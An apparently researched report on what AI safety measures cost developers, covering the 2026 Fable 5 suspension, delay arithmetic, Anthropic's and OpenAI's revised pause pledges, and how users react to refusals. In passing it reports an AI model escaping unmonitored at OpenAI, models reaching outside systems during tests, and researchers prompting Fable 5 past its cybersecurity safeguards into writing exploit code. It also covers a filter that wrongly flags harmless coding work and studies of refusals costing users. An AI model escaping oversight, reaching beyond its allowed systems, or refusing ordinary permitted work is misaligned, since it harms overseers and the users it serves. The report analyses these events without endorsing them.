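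Amodei hopes that rivals will follow Anthropic's example instead of taking advantage of it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. On the day the essay came out, OpenAI also called for limits on how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's, but according to Tech Trenches it set no threshold or timeline. Delaying pretraining would be a much bigger sacrifice for a rival than admitting a few evaluators, so OpenAI's agreement on evaluators is weak evidence that anyone will copy the delay.

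## What a late release costs: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer that holds back a finished model immediately loses the revenue it could be earning. The nearest thing to a public test of a release delay came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to both. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

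The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic's claim is self-interested, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the company had "refused to fix" the problem, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

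The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. The suspension lasted about 18 days, though McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the suspension continued to affect customers after the model returned.

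They could use every other Anthropic model throughout, as the company said in a statement that Stocktwits reported. That included Claude Opus 4.8.

The lost sales are not really part of Anthropic's alignment tax, though the new classifier's false alarms are. A developer that had released the same model with no filters would presumably have faced the same order or a harsher one. The suspension is still useful evidence of how a developer's business is affected when its best model is unavailable for a few weeks.

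### How a sudden halt differs from a planned delay

The halt was worse than a planned delay of the same length because customers had started building Fable 5 into their work, then lost it without notice or a return date. With a planned delay, they would not have had to remove the model from anything. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sends data to an export-controlled model.

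Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, which a postponed public launch would not have caused. Their loss of access may have slowed research on the next model.

Other features made the halt milder. Most businesses can't come to depend on a model in three days, and customers knew roughly what they would get back. The government also restrained Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which said it had complied with a similar request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A company that chooses to delay a release can't expect its competitors to be held back as well.

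### What happened to revenue, rivals and investors

Anthropic's account of the suspension gives no usage or revenue figures. NDTV Profit calls the shutdown "commercially costly" but doesn't estimate the cost, so the quarterly results are the remaining source for a figure.

Before the launch, Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. It took in $11.56 billion, even though Fable 5 was unavailable for the last 18 days of the quarter.

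The suspension may still have cost Anthropic money. Its annualised revenue shortly before the launch was $47 billion, so 18 days of sales came to about $2.3 billion. If Fable 5 would have added 10 per cent to those sales, the company lost about $230 million, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Revenue exceeded the forecast by 6 per cent, so a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in the results.

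Growth then slowed, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third. The suspension ended on the first day of the third quarter, so it could explain the slowdown only if customers had left and stayed away. Mowshowitz's other explanations are Fable's data retention rules, several Opus models that people disliked, an impressive GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps a seasonal dip. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the cause the biggest open question about the company's finances and suggests demand for its products may be nearing saturation.

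Anthropic could narrow this down from its own records. It could compare how fast spending grew among customers who used Fable 5 heavily in its first three days and among similar customers who didn't, in the months before and after. The comparison needs the earlier months because early users are probably more enthusiastic than the rest.

Investors and technology executives warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Anyone can download an open model's weights. The warning doesn't separate losing customers from losing a technical lead. Taking Fable 5 off sale could send customers to Chinese models, but it didn't make Chinese companies train faster, and Anthropic could continue its own research with most of its staff. Rivals who wanted to train on Fable 5's answers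 also lost access to them.

Open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, did rise from 13 per cent in April to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The suspension fell in the middle of that period, but a shift that large must have had other causes, and price is an obvious one. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

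The market reaction is also hard to interpret. A contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its listing fell 3.7 per cent, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. A fall of that size in the $965 billion at which investors had recently valued the company would be $36 billion, over 150 times the estimated loss of sales. The contract was thinly traded, with $8.6 million outstanding, but traders may also have feared that the government would order another suspension, a worry that Fortune (2026) raised at the time. Anthropic later told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

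FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the economic damage. It updated its financial model of Anthropic on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and compared the results with its earlier forecast.

| Forecast | Before the suspension | During it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Run rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in May 2027 (median) | $20 billion | $21 billion |
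| Low-end market value 90 days after listing | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |

FutureSearch put the chance of a value below the low end given here at 10 per cent. The low end recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks before the median date in the forecast. FutureSearch reasoned that the order did not cover the Opus and Sonnet models, and that Claude Code ran on those.

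These figures are one forecaster's judgements, not measurements. The 80 per cent range for the run rate was $58 billion to $149 billion, so wide that a loss of a few hundred million dollars would hardly show. The forecast is more useful for showing the kind of harm FutureSearch expected, which was a small chance of a long standoff with the government. A company that sets its own release date doesn't face that risk.

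### Sales lost and sales postponed

The suspension gives no usable figure for the cost of delay, so the cost has to be estimated from revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives an annual run rate of more than $65 billion for July, or about $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would add 10 per cent to sales, a six-week delay would forgo $0.75 billion.

Reported revenue is a better starting point than a run rate. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned before the filing that investors should use net revenue, which excludes the share that goes to cloud partners. Anthropic's amended prospectus reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is $1.29 billion a week, which changes the estimated six-week loss only slightly, to $0.77 billion.

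The 10 per cent estimate matters far more, and nobody outside the company knows the true figure. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Most of those customers would otherwise have paid for an older model, so a new one doesn't add 80 per cent to sales. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If customers moved a tenth of their spending from Opus to Fable and used the same number of tokens, sales would rise by 10 per cent. They would rise further if the better model attracted new work.

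Whether the $0.77 billion is lost depends on when the model's selling period ends. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 about 12 weeks after the June launch, so suppose a new model normally sells for 12 weeks before its successor arrives and earns an extra $129 million a week during that time.

| | On time | Six weeks late, successor on schedule | Six weeks late, successor also six weeks late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
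| Weeks on sale | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Extra sales | $1.55 billion | $0.77 billion | $1.55 billion, but later |
| Cost of the delay | None | $0.77 billion | About $18 million |

In the last column, the model is still on sale for its full 12 weeks, so the developer's only loss comes from receiving the revenue later. The $18 million is six weeks' interest on $1.55 billion at 10 per cent a year.

The $18 million is correct for one model but a minimum for the company, because the successor's extra sales also begin six weeks late. If the successor would have added another $129 million a week, the company falls $0.77 billion behind its plan while customers wait for the first model and another $0.77 billion behind while they wait for the second. It recovers these sales only if customers later buy what they would have bought earlier. Anthropic's revenue depends on use, and someone who needed help with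 a program in July won't ask for the same help in September, so much of the delayed revenue would be lost for good.

Even if customers adopt a new model slowly, a six-week delay can cost the developer much more than the first six weeks of sales. Suppose the extra sales start at zero and climb steadily to $129 million a week by the twelfth week, when a successor is due. They would total about $190 million in the first six weeks and $770 million over all twelve. A model released six weeks late still starts from zero, so if the successor comes on schedule, the late model brings in only about $190 million and the developer loses the other $580 million.

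### Customers who leave and chips that wait

This calculation assumes that Anthropic keeps all its existing customers. If 1 per cent of its sales moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there for a year, it would lose $0.67 billion, almost as much as the extra sales it gave up. If the same customers came back after three months, it would lose about $0.17 billion. The estimated loss can therefore depend more on how long customers stay away than on how many leave.

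Anthropic has reason to worry about losing a few large customers. Five customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). On average, each of the five is worth about $65 million a week, or $3.4 billion a year.

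All these figures are revenue. A developer that sells less can spend less on serving customers if it has another use for the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, $0.77 billion of extra sales would need about $113 million of compute. But Anthropic has committed to paying for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not, so if the chips reserved for the new model stood idle, it would still owe the $113 million.

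If existing customers are already waiting for capacity, the developer could sell them the same $113 million of compute. At the usual ratio of revenue to compute, that would bring in about $0.77 billion and offset the loss, except for the difference between what the new and old models earn per chip. That difference could be close to zero, because a model that costs twice as much per token may also use twice as much compute.

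Anthropic has said that demand exceeds its compute, and it kept rationing Fable 5 after the suspension. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limits on the model until 7 July, and after that had to pay for it with usage credits. So some of the chips freed by the suspension probably served Opus and Sonnet customers.

The parts combine into one formula:

C = R × [u × D × (1 − k) + s × W]

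R is weekly revenue, u is the revenue the new model would add, as a share of R, and D is the delay in weeks. k is the share of those extra sales that the developer recovers, either later or by selling the chip time to others. s is the share of existing sales that goes to rivals, and W is the number of weeks they stay there. The table uses R = $1.29 billion, D = 6 and W = 52.

| Added by the new model (u) | Recovered (k) | Moved to rivals for a year (s) | Cost of a six-week delay |
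| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | None | $0.08 billion |
| 5% | 50% | None | $0.19 billion |
| 10% | None | None | $0.77 billion |
| 10% | None | 1% | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | None | 2% | $2.9 billion |

The result ranges from about 0.1 to 4 per cent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nobody can tell from company accounts which row is right, because the accounts don't show what would have happened without the delay.

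The formula leaves out the effect on later models. A delayed public release doesn't have to slow the next model, because staff can use the finished one internally in the meantime. But postponing pretraining, as Anthropic did for at least six weeks in November, delays that model and the ones after it.

### How long a lead lasts

So far the developer's own successor has ended the selling period, but a rival's model can end it too. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of ability, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 a model stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. A model that would have led for seven weeks leads for only one if it is released six weeks late and its rivals keep to their schedules. Half of all leaders lasted no longer than the median, so many models delayed by six weeks would never lead.

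A model can keep selling after it loses first place on an index. Third place can still be good enough for most work, and Opus 4.8 kept selling after Fable 5 overtook it. The seven weeks matter most for customers who always want the best model and for the publicity that comes with a record.

Developers face a later but firmer deadline from open models, which push prices down. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer can charge a premium only until an open model reaches the same level, it has about 17 weeks to do so, and a six-week delay cuts that to about 11.

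This assumes that open developers would arrive on the same date anyway. Some of them may train on closed models' answers or copy a product once they see that it works. In that case, a delayed release also delays them, and the developer loses fewer than six of its 17 weeks. The more they depend on their own research, the closer the loss comes to six weeks.

### Customers who wait

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time, so contracts protect it less than they would a traditional software company. But for every $100 its existing customers spent in the year to September 2025, they spent roughly $900 in the next year, even counting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company whose use of Claude is growing that fast probably won't leave because a new version is six weeks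 late. The figure covers the June suspension, but it would have been very high whether or not some customers left in those weeks.

Business customers also have reasons to wait. In June, before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) put them at 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. A bank or hospital has to test its software again when it changes models, and it may prefer a supplier whose models behave predictably to one that always releases first. Such a customer might not have adopted the new model in its first six weeks anyway.

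The sudden loss of Fable 5 may have harmed those buyers more than being without it. A planned delay leaves them with the model they already use, but the suspension showed them that a model could vanish overnight, which is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready. Some customers may keep paying for one permanently, even if they went back to Fable 5 on the first day it was available again.

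## Promises tied to rivals' conduct: Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's adjustment clause

The US government imposed the June suspension, but Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop its own work if its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise was in its frontier safety framework, a document in which the developer of a leading model says what it will do if the model could cause severe harm. These frameworks are largely voluntary, and companies can change their own.

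### What the promises would cost

Most of the promises are conditional. If a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Until then, the developer has to do little more than test that the model is still below the threshold.

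| Promise | Company | Cost if triggered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter requests about chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Operating cost, and false refusals |
| Lift those filters only for trusted users | Anthropic | Withheld feature |
| Protect the model's weights from thieves | Both | Development cost, and delay if training has to wait |
| Keep a model rated "High" off the market until safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI | Delay, or a withheld product |
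| Halt development of a "Critical" model until the company has specified safeguards for that level | OpenAI | Delay to that model and perhaps its successors |

A halt is the hardest of these costs to budget for, because a developer that promises to wait for its safeguards can't know whether the wait will last six weeks or two years. The estimates for a six-week release delay ranged from under $0.1 billion to $2.9 billion.

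### How Anthropic's pledge changed

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and neither this sentence nor the 2023 one mentions competitors.

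Anthropic had already loosened smaller parts of the policy. These changes may all be sensible, but each made the promise easier to keep. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, and said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. It also dropped a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risk.

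Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the company's pause pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay only "highly capable" models (roughly, those that could double the pace of AI progress), and only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
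| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards, or too little evidence to tell | No promise to delay |

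The last row is not in the policy but follows from the other three, and it describes the situation that worries people most. If Anthropic is in the lead, its delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei himself says the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

The condition in the second row is also hard to meet, because one careless competitor cancels the promise. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and, for each, an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence that it is careful. The chance of getting that evidence for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

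Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers does not depend on what its competitors do. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Its own plan commits it to ambitious security research projects rather than to reaching that level.

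### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, those others determine how fast the field moves, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

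This argument depends on the pausing company being safer than whichever company overtakes it, and any company can believe that about itself. Anthropic also conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old promise and added an exception in case a careless competitor caught up.

The timing also looks suspicious, because Anthropic seemed close to triggering a requirement in the policy. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". However, the requirement would have been fairly easy to meet. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of a misaligned model, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway.

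The main dispute was whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. It added that earlier versions had warned of this possibility if other developers made no similar commitments. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

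A commenter on LessWrong conceded that an earlier essay about such commitments had discussed escape clauses. But the essay also described companies delaying development "if needed", and the commenter thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless others don't". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

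Both sides can be right about the text. The policy did contain language that let Anthropic out of the pledge, but readers would not have guessed this from the opening sentence, which earned Anthropic its reputation for the pledge.

In return for the looser pledge, Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and have outside experts review some of these reports. This work takes staff time but, unlike a pause, doesn't by itself stop a launch.

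### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had added a clause about rivals' conduct ten months earlier, in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI attached conditions to lowering its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it is lowering them, keep them more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

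The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI least when a competitor's safeguards are weakest. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's unfiltered model, removing OpenAI's filter adds little risk. Most of the restraint therefore comes from the requirements to announce the change publicly and to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor.

If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless competitor at 30, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 31. If every careful company had the same clause, they could all drop to just above 30, so the weakest developer would set the standard for the rest. The clause does prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to stay stricter than the other.

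OpenAI's clause is still firmer than Anthropic's when evidence about competitors is poor, as it usually is between secretive companies. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it confirms that a competitor has been careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). A related weakness is that the standard OpenAI would be adjusting is itself vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same period, called the requirements for High-rated models "super vague" and said they did not make clear how much assurance would be enough. Outsiders can't easily see a company relax a vague standard, so the duty to announce an adjustment depends on OpenAI deciding that it has made one.

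OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's special conditions don't apply to that judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. It may already have grounds for one, because open models trail the leaders by only about four months and users who download them can remove the filters.

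### Other developers and later revisions

In February 2025, two months before OpenAI's framework included its clause, Google DeepMind warned in its own framework that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would borrow from its policy, and OpenAI did, acknowledging in its 2025 framework that two kinds of safety report parallel Anthropic's. Other companies could copy a looser pledge in the same way.

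Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the collective-action argument from February and the commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has changed. In February, a model crossed it by significantly helping a moderately resourced team with expert support. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. That made the threshold harder for a model to reach, but Anthropic also widened the range of weapons that count, from those far worse than COVID-19 to those at least as bad. Changing the threshold can considerably weaken or strengthen a company's promise to pause, even if the wording about pausing stays the same.

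OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the break-in and the finding that Astra might be Critical. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, OpenAI still linked to its announcement of the 2025 edition, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation, but it sold its first Critical model before publishing the new rules.

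Who applies the rules is also disputed. OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company denies this.

Since then, both companies have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. In September OpenAI argued that international standards could solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Its late-November proposal would require developers to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, RBC-Ukraine reports.

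### Weaker promises, more pauses

In 2026, after loosening their promises, the companies publicly held back more than they ever had before. If competition had weakened their conduct as well as their promises, they should have paused less.

| Decision in 2026 | Did a published promise require it? | Had the company just had an incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public, April | No | None disclosed at the time |
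| OpenAI pauses training, August | Probably, if Astra was Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models, September | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Possibly | Yes, though tests of the model itself gave the reason |
| Anthropic delays training and releases, November | Probably not | Not according to Amodei |

Anthropic most clearly went beyond its promise when it held back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy concerns hacking. In April the company also added a sentence to the policy confirming that it was free to pause even when not required to.

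November is less clear. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which resembles the policy's test for a highly capable model. But METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities overall. Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence of a lead.

The incidents explain more of OpenAI's conduct than its framework does. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose account Constantin reports, OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A promise triggered by measured ability has no effect when the measurement is too low, and the July break-in revealed abilities the tests had missed. The August pause doesn't show whether the framework or the incident mattered more, since both gave reason to pause.

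Incidents explain Anthropic's decisions less well, although some preceded the November delays. Its models had reached outside systems during tests, and OpenAI's break-in had alarmed the whole industry. Nolan reports that Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. Amodei offers another motive in his November essay. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors copied those practices when candidates told them so. He gives no figures, but if he is right, a company can have a commercial reason to restrain itself without a written pledge.

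These pauses show that a company can drop its promise and still pause. They don't show that the promises were worthless, because both companies paused under fairly easy conditions. Both were at or near the front of the field, and the training halts of known length ranged from 11 days to a planned six weeks or more. Anthropic's old pledge set no limit on how long a pause could last.

Anthropic tied its November release pause to its misuse classifiers. Under the 2025 policy, if the paused models could have caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would have had to wait until the classifiers improved. Under the 2026 wording, it could end the pause early without breaking its commitment.

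A harder test would be a company that trails its competitors, has had no recent incident and needs several more months to finish a safeguard. Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on competitors. He believes AI can be built safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise applies if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible, but not in the more likely case that it is possible and Anthropic is late with the safeguards.

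## Which safety costs users, investors and rivals can see

A developer that ties its promises to its rivals' safeguards has to find out what those safeguards are. Customers and shareholders have a similar difficulty, because they can't see most safety work. They can leave because of a safety cost, or reward the care behind it, only if they notice the cost.

### How users react to refusals

Users notice refusals at once and tend to mind them. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 of these votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36 per cent to 8 per cent.

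That drop probably overstates the damage to a product. A voter sees the refusal next to another model's answer, while a customer usually sees only the refusal. The requests that models refuse are also unusual, and Kireyev notes that Pasch does not adjust for this. A vote against an answer also costs the developer much less than a cancelled subscription.

Kireyev's own study looked at whether people carried on with the conversation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev found such cases in two public collections of real conversations, and compared how often users wrote again after the model's first reply. The quantity to estimate is

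τ = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ]

When a model refuses, researchers can observe whether the user writes again, but not whether the user would have written again after an answer. Kireyev estimated the second outcome from conversations with similar wording and a similar risk score in which the model did answer.

The study covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who wrote again. The drop ranged from 2.9 percentage points in one set of GPT-4o conversations to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated drop was 0.2 points, with a margin of error from a 0.7-point drop to a 0.3-point rise.

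In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make users more likely to write again, though the margin of error was very wide. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the request. Someone who rephrases a refused question three times counts as engaged, so the method may understate how annoyed people are. It also doesn't measure whether they cancelled their accounts, and the models studied are much older than the filters of 2026.

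Even the largest effect would barely change a developer's total usage. Suppose people start 10 million conversations a month and the developer's filter refuses 0.38 per cent of them, as Anthropic's 2025 filter did. If each refusal cut the chance of a further message by 17.4 percentage points, about 6,600 more conversations would end early, or 0.07 per cent of the total.

Companion apps and role-play services would lose far more, because their users send many more risky requests. These companies usually rent a model from a developer and cannot change which requests it refuses. Kireyev's method costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations and lets them measure how much they lose from refusals. Knowing that figure gives them a better reason to change supplier.

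### The manner of a refusal

A developer can also affect how badly users react to a refusal by changing how the model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes an experiment in which people (about 480, according to Kireyev) chose a topic, chatted with a model and rated its replies. Compared with a full answer, direct refusals consistently got the worst reactions. Partial compliance, in which the model gives some of the requested help, worsened reactions the least.

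The way the model responded explained about 52 per cent of the variation in one set of ratings, and the other factors explained very little. It also explained 21.9 per cent of the variation in participants' judgements of whether a reply was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained 0.04 per cent. If that holds for real customers, a developer gets little credit for correctly choosing which users to refuse.

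Partial compliance can still help an attacker, because the harmless-looking part of an answer may be the part they need. Passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5, is a related compromise.

Explaining a refusal also helps. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants received no refusals, a few without an explanation, a few with one, or many with one. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even with an explanation, average satisfaction with all the replies was slightly lower than in the group that received no refusals.

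Participants in the same experiment rated made-up answers above refusals. The model refused because it could not answer, so the result may not carry over to safety refusals. In both cases, though, the user sees the refusal and may never learn what harm or error it prevented.

Developers behave as if users care about these costs. In early September Anthropic advertised its more precise biology filter and roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which was warning customers that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might stop legitimate work. Anthropic was weeks away from publishing its prospectus, so it also had investors to please.

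### Prices, waiting times and work that users never see

Users also see the price and notice the delay, but they can't tell how much of either comes from safety. Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak put the price of processing text at $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026, so it halved roughly every four months. If a developer had passed on the whole cost of a filter that added 23.7 per cent to compute, its customers would have got each price cut about six weeks later. This comparison is rough, because part of the fall comes from people moving to cheaper models, but it shows why hardly anyone would notice the filter in the bill.

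A slow answer may be due to a safety monitor, a busy server or a model that reasons for longer. Users can identify the cause only when the developer tells them, as when ChatGPT asks them to review a paused task.

Only some customers can see performance loss. Programmers who use a model through an API can run the same tasks on several suppliers' models and compare the results, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that they can switch particularly easily. Someone who uses only one chatbot has nothing to compare it with, so they can't tell when safety training has made an answer less practical, as it often did in tests by Yoon and colleagues.

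Users don't see how long a model spent in testing or how many people worked on safety. They would not have learned that GPT-4o had one week of tests for catastrophic risks if insiders had not talked to reporters. Users also don't notice a delayed release when they haven't heard of the model, so they see the delay only if the developer announces it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What Anthropic told investors

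Investors have had one detailed document to work from, the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. Nearly a third of it covers risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Several of them concern safety costs:

- Anthropic's safety measures "could slow" its progress compared with rivals that do not restrain themselves in the same way, as Yeni Şafak reports.
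- The company had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month.
- New models might arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.
- It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

The State of AI, a news site, argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because a company is legally liable for what it tells potential investors. That liability is a good reason to believe that the pretraining delay happened, but it also encourages companies to list anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common.

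The warnings are therefore reliable but vague. A company could write that safety "could slow" its progress whether it expected to lose a day or a year. The pretraining delay is more useful because an investor could compare "more than a month" with the few months that usually separate the leading developers.

The prospectus was a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. Mowshowitz concluded from it in October that the company would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build its successors. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. An investor who accepted that reading would have seen the wait as restricting the core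 plan, even though it delays research by only a few days.

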